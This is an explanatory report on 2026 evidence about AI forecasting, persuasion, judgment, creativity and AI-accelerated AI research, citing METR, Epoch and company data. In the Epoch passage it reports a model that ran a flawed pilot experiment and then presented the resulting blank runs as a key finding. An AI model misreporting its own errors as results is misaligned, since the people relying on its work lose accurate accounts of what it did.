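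Forecasting contests score probabilities in a way that rewards forecasters, on average, for giving the number they believe. When the forecasting site Metaculus compares two teams on a yes-or-no question, one team's score is 100 × ln(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the probability that team gave to the actual outcome and *q* is the probability the other team gave it. If a team of bots gives an event a 70% chance and a team of professionals gives it 80%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.7/0.8), or about −13, if the event happens. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.3/0.2), or about +41. The professionals lose more points by being wrong than they gain by being right because their forecast was more confident.

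Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the average score per question for the best bots against Metaculus's professional forecasters:

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that when the professionals gave the actual outcome a 60% chance, the bots typically gave it about 49%. At a score of −0.26, they would give it 59.8%. If the two teams were equally skilled, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the summer's about 94% of the time. Any difference in skill is probably small, though this result doesn't prove the teams are equal.

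The near-tie applies only to the best bots. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12 against the professionals. Professionals also took the top four places in the individual ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest, open to both people and machines. The news agency AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the cup that ended in September. No AI had won before, and as late as July, Metaculus forecasters gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports. A cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. A bot from the company Preseen came third in the spring but was 40th partway through the summer. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) calls such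 placings "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head competition, even though he works with Preseen and so had a reason to play them up.

Superforecasters have raised several objections to claims that AI has caught up with them. Most concern ForecastBench, the benchmark on which the Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI has probably reached parity. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* collects them:

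- The superforecasters made their predictions once, in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions. The benchmark adjusts for difficulty, which adds uncertainty to the comparison.
- Many questions are about weather, sports and financial data, where quick access to numbers helps more than judgment does.
- The organizers test several AI systems every two weeks, so one of them may eventually pass by luck.
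- The benchmark leaves out teamwork, updating a forecast as news arrives, and deciding which questions to ask.

Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but these complaints are reasonable. The Metaculus comparison avoids the first one, because professionals and bots forecast the same questions in the same season. It also compares a team of bots with a team of people. It doesn't show whether bots or people are better at choosing questions, or at predicting what will happen in twenty years.

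De Neufville argued in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He changed his mind partly because he now thinks judgment matters less in forecasting than he used to think. People often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long, but an AI agent can do that analysis. Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. De Neufville estimates that a model can do in half an hour what would take him a week.

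If he is right, AI can replace some of what looks like judgment with a large amount of ordinary research. That research is also cheap. Astral Codex Ten asked an AI forecaster for the probability that the rate of colds in the United States would fall by half by 2040. It answered 7% after five minutes, at a cost of $8. A second AI forecaster gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave between 5% and 10%. The three forecasts are close, but nobody can check their accuracy until 2040.

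Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections. They argued that much of what happens is unpredictable and that people already forecast nearly as well as is possible. If an event really has a 70% chance, the best possible forecast is 70%, however intelligent the forecaster. So far, the best bots have matched professional forecasters but not clearly beaten them, which is consistent with the prediction.

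Astral Codex Ten proposes using this prediction as a test. If AI forecasters stop improving once they match the best people, the human level may be a real barrier in other skills too. If they keep improving, we should expect AI to pass that level in other skills as well. According to the blog, there should be a good indication by mid-2027 and a decisive answer a year later. Continued improvement would clearly count against Narayanan and Kapoor. But if the AI forecasters leveled off, the cause could be the randomness of events, which would not stop AI from designing experiments or running a company better than people do.

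### Persuading people

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

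The donations are stronger evidence of persuasion than stated opinions, because people can say they have changed their minds without meaning it, but giving costs them money. They make it harder to believe that skilled people are already about as persuasive as anyone could be. They don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction as worded, because someone can donate to a good cause without acting against their own interests.

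Persuasion has fast feedback, even though it may seem a very human skill. A developer can find out within minutes whether someone changed an answer or made a donation, and can repeat the conversation with thousands of other people. A diplomat who needs another government's trust for ten years has no comparably quick way to measure success.

### Work that only experts can assess

AI agents do much worse when they can't easily tell whether they are making progress. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, describes a study of the most capable models inside four AI companies. When progress was easy to verify, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker on challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or predicting what an adversary would do. The study included eight open-ended challenges, from breaking into METR's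 computer systems to working out how to imitate sunlight.

In the measurements METR published in November, Kinniment and colleagues added more tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, which METR's researchers scored. METR describes the work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both results appear in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Matt Putz, who worked on the study, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Experts have to read every answer, so researchers can't collect thousands of results as they do for mathematics.

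In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report how the research group Epoch AI tested six models on its own work. Each model attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, drafting short articles and planning research projects, and was judged by the standards Epoch sets for its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

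They may have met mostly the easier requirements, so the 65% figure doesn't mean they were 65% of the way to doing the job. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to finish, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A careful person might make the same setup mistake, but would probably question the blank results.

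Models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. Hong and colleagues had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that task.

A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on newer models, and again none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, the same as its predecessor. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, a gain of 17 points in a month if the two rounds are comparable. The two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so such scores are evidently a poor guide to which of two leading models would do better office work.

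The weakest results come from TASTE, a test by Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) in which a model reads two proposals for AI safety research and picks the better one. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

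A model that guessed on all 92 pairs in TASTE would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best model's score is barely distinguishable from luck, and a score slightly below 50% may be due to chance. The test is still good evidence that models are worse than experts at this kind of choice, because the experts' 77% is well outside the range of guessing. It is too small to show whether models are slowly improving.

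### A lasting limit or a delay?

Some researchers think this gap will last as long as developers rely on checkable answers for training. There is no reliable score for choosing research directions, so a model can improve at this only if skills from other training carry over. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures of AI ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect the gap to widen. The TASTE rerun fits this view, since newer models did no better even though AI had improved enormously at mathematics during those months.

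Other evidence suggests that AI's judgment improves too, but later. METR rated the tasks in its original 2025 paper on time horizons for "messiness", using 16 features such as mistakes that can't be undone and success that is hard to measure. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, messiness lowered AI's performance more than people's, but AI improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. If the rates were equal, AI would reach a given level on messy tasks a fixed time after reaching it on tidy ones. For example, if the messy tasks it could handle were only an eighth as long as the tidy ones, it would be three doublings behind, or about 11 months at the current pace. However, METR could score even its messiest tasks, so this finding may not extend to work whose quality experts dispute.

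METR's ratings of AI-designed tests also support a delay, since models went from clearly failing to borderline passing in a year. So does forecasting, where the best bots made up nearly 20 points in about the same time. But forecasting questions eventually resolve, so developers can train models on thousands of known outcomes, whereas philosophical arguments have no confirmed answers to train on. Developers can use ratings from people or other models instead, but this risks teaching a model to sound convincing rather than to be right.

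A delay of months or a few years therefore seems the better explanation for work whose results are clear but take time to arrive, such as forecasts and many business decisions. For work where even experts disagree, the evidence consists of a few small tests with conflicting results.

Repeating those tests would help show whether models' judgment is only developing late or faces a lasting limit, provided the tasks and the human standard stay the same and the graders don't know whether a person or a model did the work. If it is only developing late, models should start to meet Epoch's standard on one task after another over the next year or two, and their TASTE scores should rise toward 77%. If the limit is lasting, several more generations of models will improve at mathematics while their results on these tests barely change.

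Even rising scores would be hard to interpret. AI companies can pay experts to grade research proposals and train models on the grades, which would raise TASTE scores even if no skill carried over from mathematics. This matters more to someone trying to predict which abilities will improve next than to an employer, who only wants the work done well. To find out whether skills carry over, researchers would need to test kinds of judgment that no company has trained for. They could also have models and experts choose among real research projects, fund some of each side's picks, and check a few years later which succeeded. That would be slow and expensive, but the result would not depend on whether the experts had good taste.

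## Creativity: ideas, writing and art

Researchers can't check whether a poem is good the way they can check a forecast, so they use indirect measures of creativity, each of which captures only part of it. By most of these measures, AI matches or beats the average person, and in short passages it has beaten trained writers. But its outputs also resemble one another more than people's do, which becomes clear only when many of them are compared.

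### How researchers measure creativity

Psychologists have long tested divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas. In the Alternative Uses Task, a person lists uses for an everyday object. Building a house is a typical use for a brick, and holding down papers is a more creative one. In the Divergent Association Task, a person names ten words that are as different from one another as possible, and software scores the list. These tests don't measure how well a person chooses among ideas or develops them.

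Researchers judge finished work by asking experts to rate it, or by having readers choose between two pieces without telling them who or what made each one. They can also have someone carry out an idea to see whether it works. This gives the most convincing evidence of an idea's value, but it is slow and expensive.

The philosopher Margaret Boden described three kinds of creativity. Combination joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a metaphor does. Exploration produces something new within an existing style, such as another sonnet or blues song. Transformation changes the rules of the style to allow work that was impossible before, as composers did when they stopped writing in a fixed key.

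Tests of divergent thinking mostly measure combination, or only the ability to produce the unrelated ideas it needs. Ratings and blind preferences suit exploration, such as writing a sonnet, because readers already know what a good one is like. They may count against transformation. Critics mocked the first Impressionist exhibition in 1874, and a blind vote that year would probably have favored a conventional landscape over a Monet. Carrying out an idea can reveal creativity of any kind, but the value of changing the rules may take decades to become clear, and no study of AI has run that long.

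### Lists of unrelated words

To score a list of words, software represents each word as a long series of numbers, called an embedding. Words used in similar contexts have similar embeddings. The software then calculates the cosine similarity of each pair of words, which is 1 if their embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 if the words are unrelated. The score is 100 × (1 − the average similarity). *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports an average score of about 81 among 26,585 people, which corresponds to an average similarity of 0.19.

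*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of models with people. It compares scores on the test for models released up to June 2025 with those of 100,000 people. GPT-4 and several later models beat the average person, but none matched the average of the top half of people, and the top tenth scored higher still. If human scores follow a bell curve, the average of the top half is at about the 79th percentile, so the best models scored somewhere between the 50th and 79th percentiles.

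Larger models may not change this much. Zhuo and colleagues tested 35 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that larger models scored higher, but each further increase in size helped less. The same happened when the models wrote film synopses. Some of the sizes are guesses because companies don't publish them for closed models, but the pattern held without those models.

The bigger problem is that a program can score well on the test without being creative. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) had a program draw nouns at random from a dictionary, and no family of language models outscored it. The test is useful for people because those who do well on it also tend to do well on other tests of creativity, but a model's high score is little evidence that the model is creative.

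Nakajima and colleagues then asked for words that were related to a cue, such as "unity", but different from one another. Smaller model families often did best, while the more advanced ones chose words that fit the cue well but varied less. The researchers suspect that training models to give appropriate answers makes those answers less varied.

Older results are now mostly of historical interest. In *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, Chen and Ding (2023) found that GPT-4 scored higher than 96% of people on the unrelated-words test, whereas Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that it scored higher than 72% even at its most random setting. A percentile that varies this much with the sample of people and the model's settings deserves little weight.

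### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford asked experts in language technology to review research proposals without telling them whether a person or an AI system had written each one. The reviewers rated the AI proposals as significantly more novel than the human ones. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament.

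The obvious next step was to try the ideas. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, randomly assigned 43 researchers a human or AI idea, and each spent about 100 hours carrying it out and writing a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the results, again without knowing where the ideas came from:

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, carried out |
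|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas fell significantly further on all four measures. They ended slightly behind the human ideas, but with only 43 projects the gap could be due to chance. The reviewers found both groups of projects about equally faithful to the original ideas and equally well programmed, so poor execution doesn't seem to explain the fall. A more likely reason is that readers of a proposal have to guess whether the method will work, while readers of a finished paper can see the results. The proposals' scores were mostly a weak guide to how the projects turned out. The AI ideas that had seemed most exciting as proposals tended to seem less exciting once carried out.

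The AI ideas came from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the experiment is weak evidence about current models. Claude's proposal to use theta lifts on the Riemann hypothesis has since held up when tried, although in mathematics a checker can quickly expose a bad idea. The experiment is still a good reason to distrust ratings of ideas that nobody has tried.

### Stories and literary style

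Readers who don't know whether a person or an AI wrote a short story now tend to find AI's stories about as good as people's. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people rated human and AI stories on 11 aspects of creativity. AI scored significantly higher on two, authenticity and elaboration, and the other differences were not significant. An AI judge strongly favored the AI stories, so creative-writing benchmarks that use AI judges may overstate AI's ability.

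MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds* describes an experiment in which 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by AI. Readers often rated the AI stories higher. With only six stories, the result may depend on which ones the researchers used. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that in two further tests with about 900 people, participants correctly identified whether a person or AI had written a story 39% and 52% of the time. Those who said they had a literary background were less accurate.

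A New York Times quiz in March 2026 paired AI passages with ones by writers including Cormac McCarthy and Ursula K. Le Guin. More than 86,000 people took it, and 54% preferred the AI passages, according to SmarterX's *The New York Times Pitted AI Against Legendary Authors*. But the blogger mleddy (2026), in *AI or Humans?*, points out that Claude chose the human passages before writing its own versions, and that some of those passages were not especially good.

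Trained readers are less likely than general readers to prefer AI writing. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate programs to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 celebrated authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions. The writers then compared human and AI passages blind, never judging their own work. They preferred the human passage 82.7% of the time, according to *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), which appears to describe the same experiment. A group of 516 general readers leaned toward the AI passages for quality.

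The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time. After this, the expert readers had a 58% chance of choosing the AI passage for quality, and the general readers had a 70% chance. The median cost was $81 per author. Detection software had caught 97% of the earlier AI passages but caught only 3% of these, in part because the extra training had removed clichés. The experts agreed with one another fairly well about which passages were better, but the general readers hardly agreed at all, so their 70% reflects an overall preference for the AI passages more than a shared standard of quality.

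In Boden's terms, this was a limited kind of exploration. The authors had already invented the styles, the instructions specified what each passage should contain, and a 450-word passage doesn't need a plot.

Longer stories by AI and humans still differ in structure. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,272 published short stories with versions written by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models worked from premises that AI had inferred from the originals, and their versions were typically around 5,000 words long. Narrators explained the theme in 77% of AI stories and 52% of human ones, and 79% of AI stories had no subplots, compared with 57% of human ones. Human authors jumped around in time more and wrote more morally ambiguous heroes. Some readers may prefer the tidier AI stories, which could help explain why AI does well in blind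 tests with the general public.

### Music, images and humor

Researchers have mostly tested whether people can recognize AI music, not whether they like it. Listeners in *Melody or Machine* (2025) chose which of two songs sounded more realistic, and some AI systems ranked above human composers. *Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) used songs that people had made with Suno, a commercial music generator. Listeners picked out the AI song more reliably when the two songs in a pair were similar, and they often relied on the vocals.

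The best-known results for images are several years old. A picture made with the image generator Midjourney won a fine art competition at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander ran a quiz on human and AI pictures. Max Read's *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* describes the results as similar to those of the Times quiz.

Humor is the hardest to score. In *HumorGen* (2026), three people compared 60 pairs of jokes about news headlines, and all three agreed on about a third of the pairs, compared with the quarter expected by chance. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) examined answers from *oogiri*, a Japanese comedy game in which players improvise funny replies, and found that AI's ratings of funniness correlated only weakly with people's (0.17 to 0.27). Developers therefore have no reliable score for training a model to be funny.

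### The sameness of AI output

An AI story can be better than a person's, even though AI stories as a group are more alike than people's. In 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found a similar pattern among people who wrote with AI's help, whose stories were more creative individually but more similar as a group.

A high score on one list in the unrelated-words test doesn't show whether a model repeats the same words across lists. In the study by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo used "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists, while the most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4% of theirs. At those rates, two lists from the model would both contain "ocean" about 81% of the time, while two people would both write "car" about once in 5,000 tries.

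*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, made the broader claim that different companies' models also give similar answers. They asked 25 models, 50 times each, to write a metaphor about time, and reported that the answers formed just two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues gave 15 newer models nearly the same request. Of 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river, and the rest used dozens of other images, including a pickpocket and a glacier. "Two clusters" was therefore the wrong description, but the answers still varied little. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

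Their more important criticism concerns how the original study measured similarity. Jiang and colleagues compared embeddings of whole answers and treated a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Their baseline was answers to unrelated requests, which typically score about 0.11. But two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even when the ideas differed, such pairs typically scored about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains after this correction. Neither team asked people for metaphors about time, and many people might have chosen a river too.

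In *StoryScope*, Russell and colleagues measured how unusual the narrative choices were in human and AI stories. Among six stories written from the same premise, the human one was the most unusual 58% of the time, compared with 17% expected by chance. This is partly because the human stories came from many authors and the AI stories from only five models. The comparison is therefore an unfair test of whether one model is less inventive than one writer, but it is a realistic picture of what happens when many people get their stories from the same few models.

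AI's ideas are recognizable even after a person rewrites them. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested this with stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to AI 98% of the time. Being recognizable doesn't make a writer unoriginal. In the same paper, Claude Opus 5.5 could identify who wrote 92% of stories by writers it said it knew well.

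Several remedies have had mixed results:

- **More randomness.** Developers can raise a model's "temperature", which makes it choose less likely words more often. GPT-4 then repeated itself less, but Nakajima and colleagues found no consistent effect on novelty across model families.
- **Different sampling.** Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, another way of choosing each next word, and it barely reduced the sameness. They concluded that developers would have to change how they train models.
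- **Better instructions.** Schaeffer and colleagues reject that conclusion because changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. This costs almost nothing, but a user has to think of it.
- **Editing.** When Russell and colleagues had AI edit out clichés and overwriting, their software could still identify the stories from their plots and structure almost as well as before.

Training a model on one author's work makes its prose less generic, but the variety comes from the human authors. Chakrabarty and colleagues told the models what to write about, so it is unknown whether this training would also vary the plots.

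Sameness matters most for the rarest work, because a transformation would presumably have to come from there. In *StoryScope*, 3.0% of human stories were among the most unusual 1%, compared with 0.6% of AI stories. But there were five AI stories for every human one, so AI wrote about half of that top 1%. A model can therefore make up for producing unusual stories less often by writing more. Someone then has to find the few unusual stories that are also good, and AI judges are poorly suited to this because they favor AI writing.

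### Does creativity need intention or experience?

Some people would say that none of this is creativity, because creating means making something on purpose and for reasons, usually drawing on one's own experience. Wind can leave a beautiful and unique pattern in sand, but nobody calls the wind creative. In *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?*, Tures quotes the Times's objection that AI "can never be truly creative" because it lacks experience of the world. A language model has never lost a parent, so whatever it writes about grief in an elegy comes from what people have written.

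The usual reply is that this argument concerns credit and meaning, not performance. If a model designs a better bridge, the bridge carries traffic whether or not the model intended anything. Boden similarly thought that computers could certainly produce work that appears creative, but that whether they are *really* creative is partly a moral question about how we want to treat them. Under the US Copyright Office's guidance, protection also depends on whether a person had enough creative control, not on how good the result is.

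The reply works well for bridges and theorems but less well for art, because people often care who made something and why. A memoir loses most of its value if its author invented the life it describes. In March 2026 the publisher Hachette withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl* after detection software classified about 78% of it as AI-generated, although the text had not changed. The winner of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize faced accusations of using AI and was cleared.

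How much ordinary readers care about human authorship is less certain. In *Know Your Author* (2026), labeling a short story as human or AI made no reliable difference to its ratings, though an experiment with roughly 250 participants could have missed a small effect. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that readers in the six-story experiment still valued human authorship more, even though they often rated AI stories higher. If that preference lasts, AI could write better stories than most people without replacing human writers, much as Stockfish has not replaced human chess players.

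## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

AI companies already give much of their research work to AI, and they have little reason to care whether a person or an AI thought of a new training method, as long as it works. Forecasts of superintelligence within a few years depend on how much this use of AI speeds up the development of better models.

### How the loop works

Suppose AI does all of a company's research on a fixed stock of chips and finds an improvement that doubles the research those chips can do. The next improvement of that size will probably be harder to find, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. If it takes 1.5 times as much work as the first, the company will find it in 75% of the time the first one took, since research now goes twice as fast. If it takes three times as much work, the company will need 50% more time than it did for the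 first.

If the first improvement took 12 months, the waits in the easier case would be 12, 9, 6.75 months and so on. The total would never exceed 48 months, however many improvements there were. This would be an intelligence explosion, though physical limits on computing would eventually stop it. In the harder case, the waits would grow from 12 to 18 to 27 months and so on, and progress would slow.

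People still do much of the research, so the real loop is weaker than this. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that as discoveries got harder, companies used to compensate by hiring more people and buying more chips. If AI doubles the pace of progress, the easy discoveries run out twice as fast, but hiring doesn't speed up to match. AI's contribution then has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

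### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence is the assessment of Anthropic that METR published on November 5, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, but did not try the unreleased models themselves.

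METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well.

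METR also weighed evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Ryan Greenblatt, who follows the field closely, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

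METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. On that guess, an overall speedup of 1.9 means that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). The 1.7 figure led the AI Futures Project to move its forecasts earlier. AI's part would be about 1.2 if the overall speedup were 1.3, and 2.6 if it were 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks causes other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025 and that AI later became the main cause. So far AI mostly helps people do research. It cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life."

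Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. These disclosures are reassuring, but outsiders still can't check the 80% figure.

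Anthropic's own estimate was similar. Brinsa reports that in August the company publicly described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold, while the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of two to define dramatic acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has now crossed the line for dramatic acceleration. The plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3, so nobody can say with confidence whether the company's speedup is above or below 2.

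### Other explanations for the faster scores

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024. The best scores on the public version of the index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when developers introduced models trained to reason at length. OpenAI's models produced that change, and Anthropic's scores showed no similar speedup until late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, by about the same factor. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused the first speedup, and Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

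This fits METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025. It also fits METR's finding that the speedup falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. AI may also be helping Anthropic more than its rivals. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outsider's account, estimates that the speedup in engineering is larger at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and much larger than at Google DeepMind.

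The estimated speedup also depends on which model marks the start of the new trend. *Over eight months of progress in two* examined Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. If the new trend starts with Claude Opus 4.5, growth in the index rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it starts one model later, with Opus 4.6, the factor is 4.28, mostly because of a single jump of about eight points in two months. That jump might have come from one larger model, without any lasting change in pace.

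Mowshowitz concedes that a single jump could explain the public models' scores, but scores for newer internal models kept rising quickly afterward, which makes that explanation less likely. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well. The acceleration is therefore fairly well supported. The evidence for its cause is weaker, because nostalgebraist's explanation also predicts a lasting increase and METR's best reasons for blaming AI are secret.

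### What agents can do without help

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures something different, which is how often the company's agents finish research tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's estimates:

| Research task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
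| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depends on the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks writing the code that runs finished models for users. Researchers chose which tasks to give agents, so these figures don't show what share of all research AI could do. If researchers have started giving agents harder tasks, agents may have improved more than the table suggests. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users run up AI bills of as much as $23,000 a day, but that OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development.

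In September, OpenAI said it was running 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday in its research organization. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that this figure counts how long the agents run. Even an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday.

None of these figures shows that agents could run a whole research program alone. AI remains weak at some judgment tasks, including choosing research directions, but it can still speed up researchers' work considerably as long as people choose the questions and catch the mistakes.

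### How much faster researchers feel

The highest estimates come from researchers' own reports. In informal Slack polls using emoji votes, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence. An earlier survey of Anthropic's heavy users gave a median speedup of 2 times and a mean of more than 3, but *wunan's Shortform* doubts even those numbers because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

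In a randomized trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them 20% faster. AI has improved so much since then that the slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools. But the programmers were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down, which is a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed.

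Company surveys have other problems. In February, Anthropic used one to argue that its models could not yet automate research. METR (2026) reviewed the survey and thought it provided little evidence because the sample was small and the questions were badly framed, with too few possible answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no." Those errors made AI look less useful, so surveys can mislead in either direction.

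### Why faster coding may not mean faster research

The usual objection to all these figures is that speeding up one part of a job does nothing for the rest, a point Narayanan makes about software engineering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain.

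Suppose a research project takes ten days, half of them spent on coding, and coding becomes eight times faster. The five days of coding shrink to 0.625, but the other five days of work remain. The project now takes 5.625 days, so output rises to only about 1.8 times its previous level. Even if coding took no time, output would only double.

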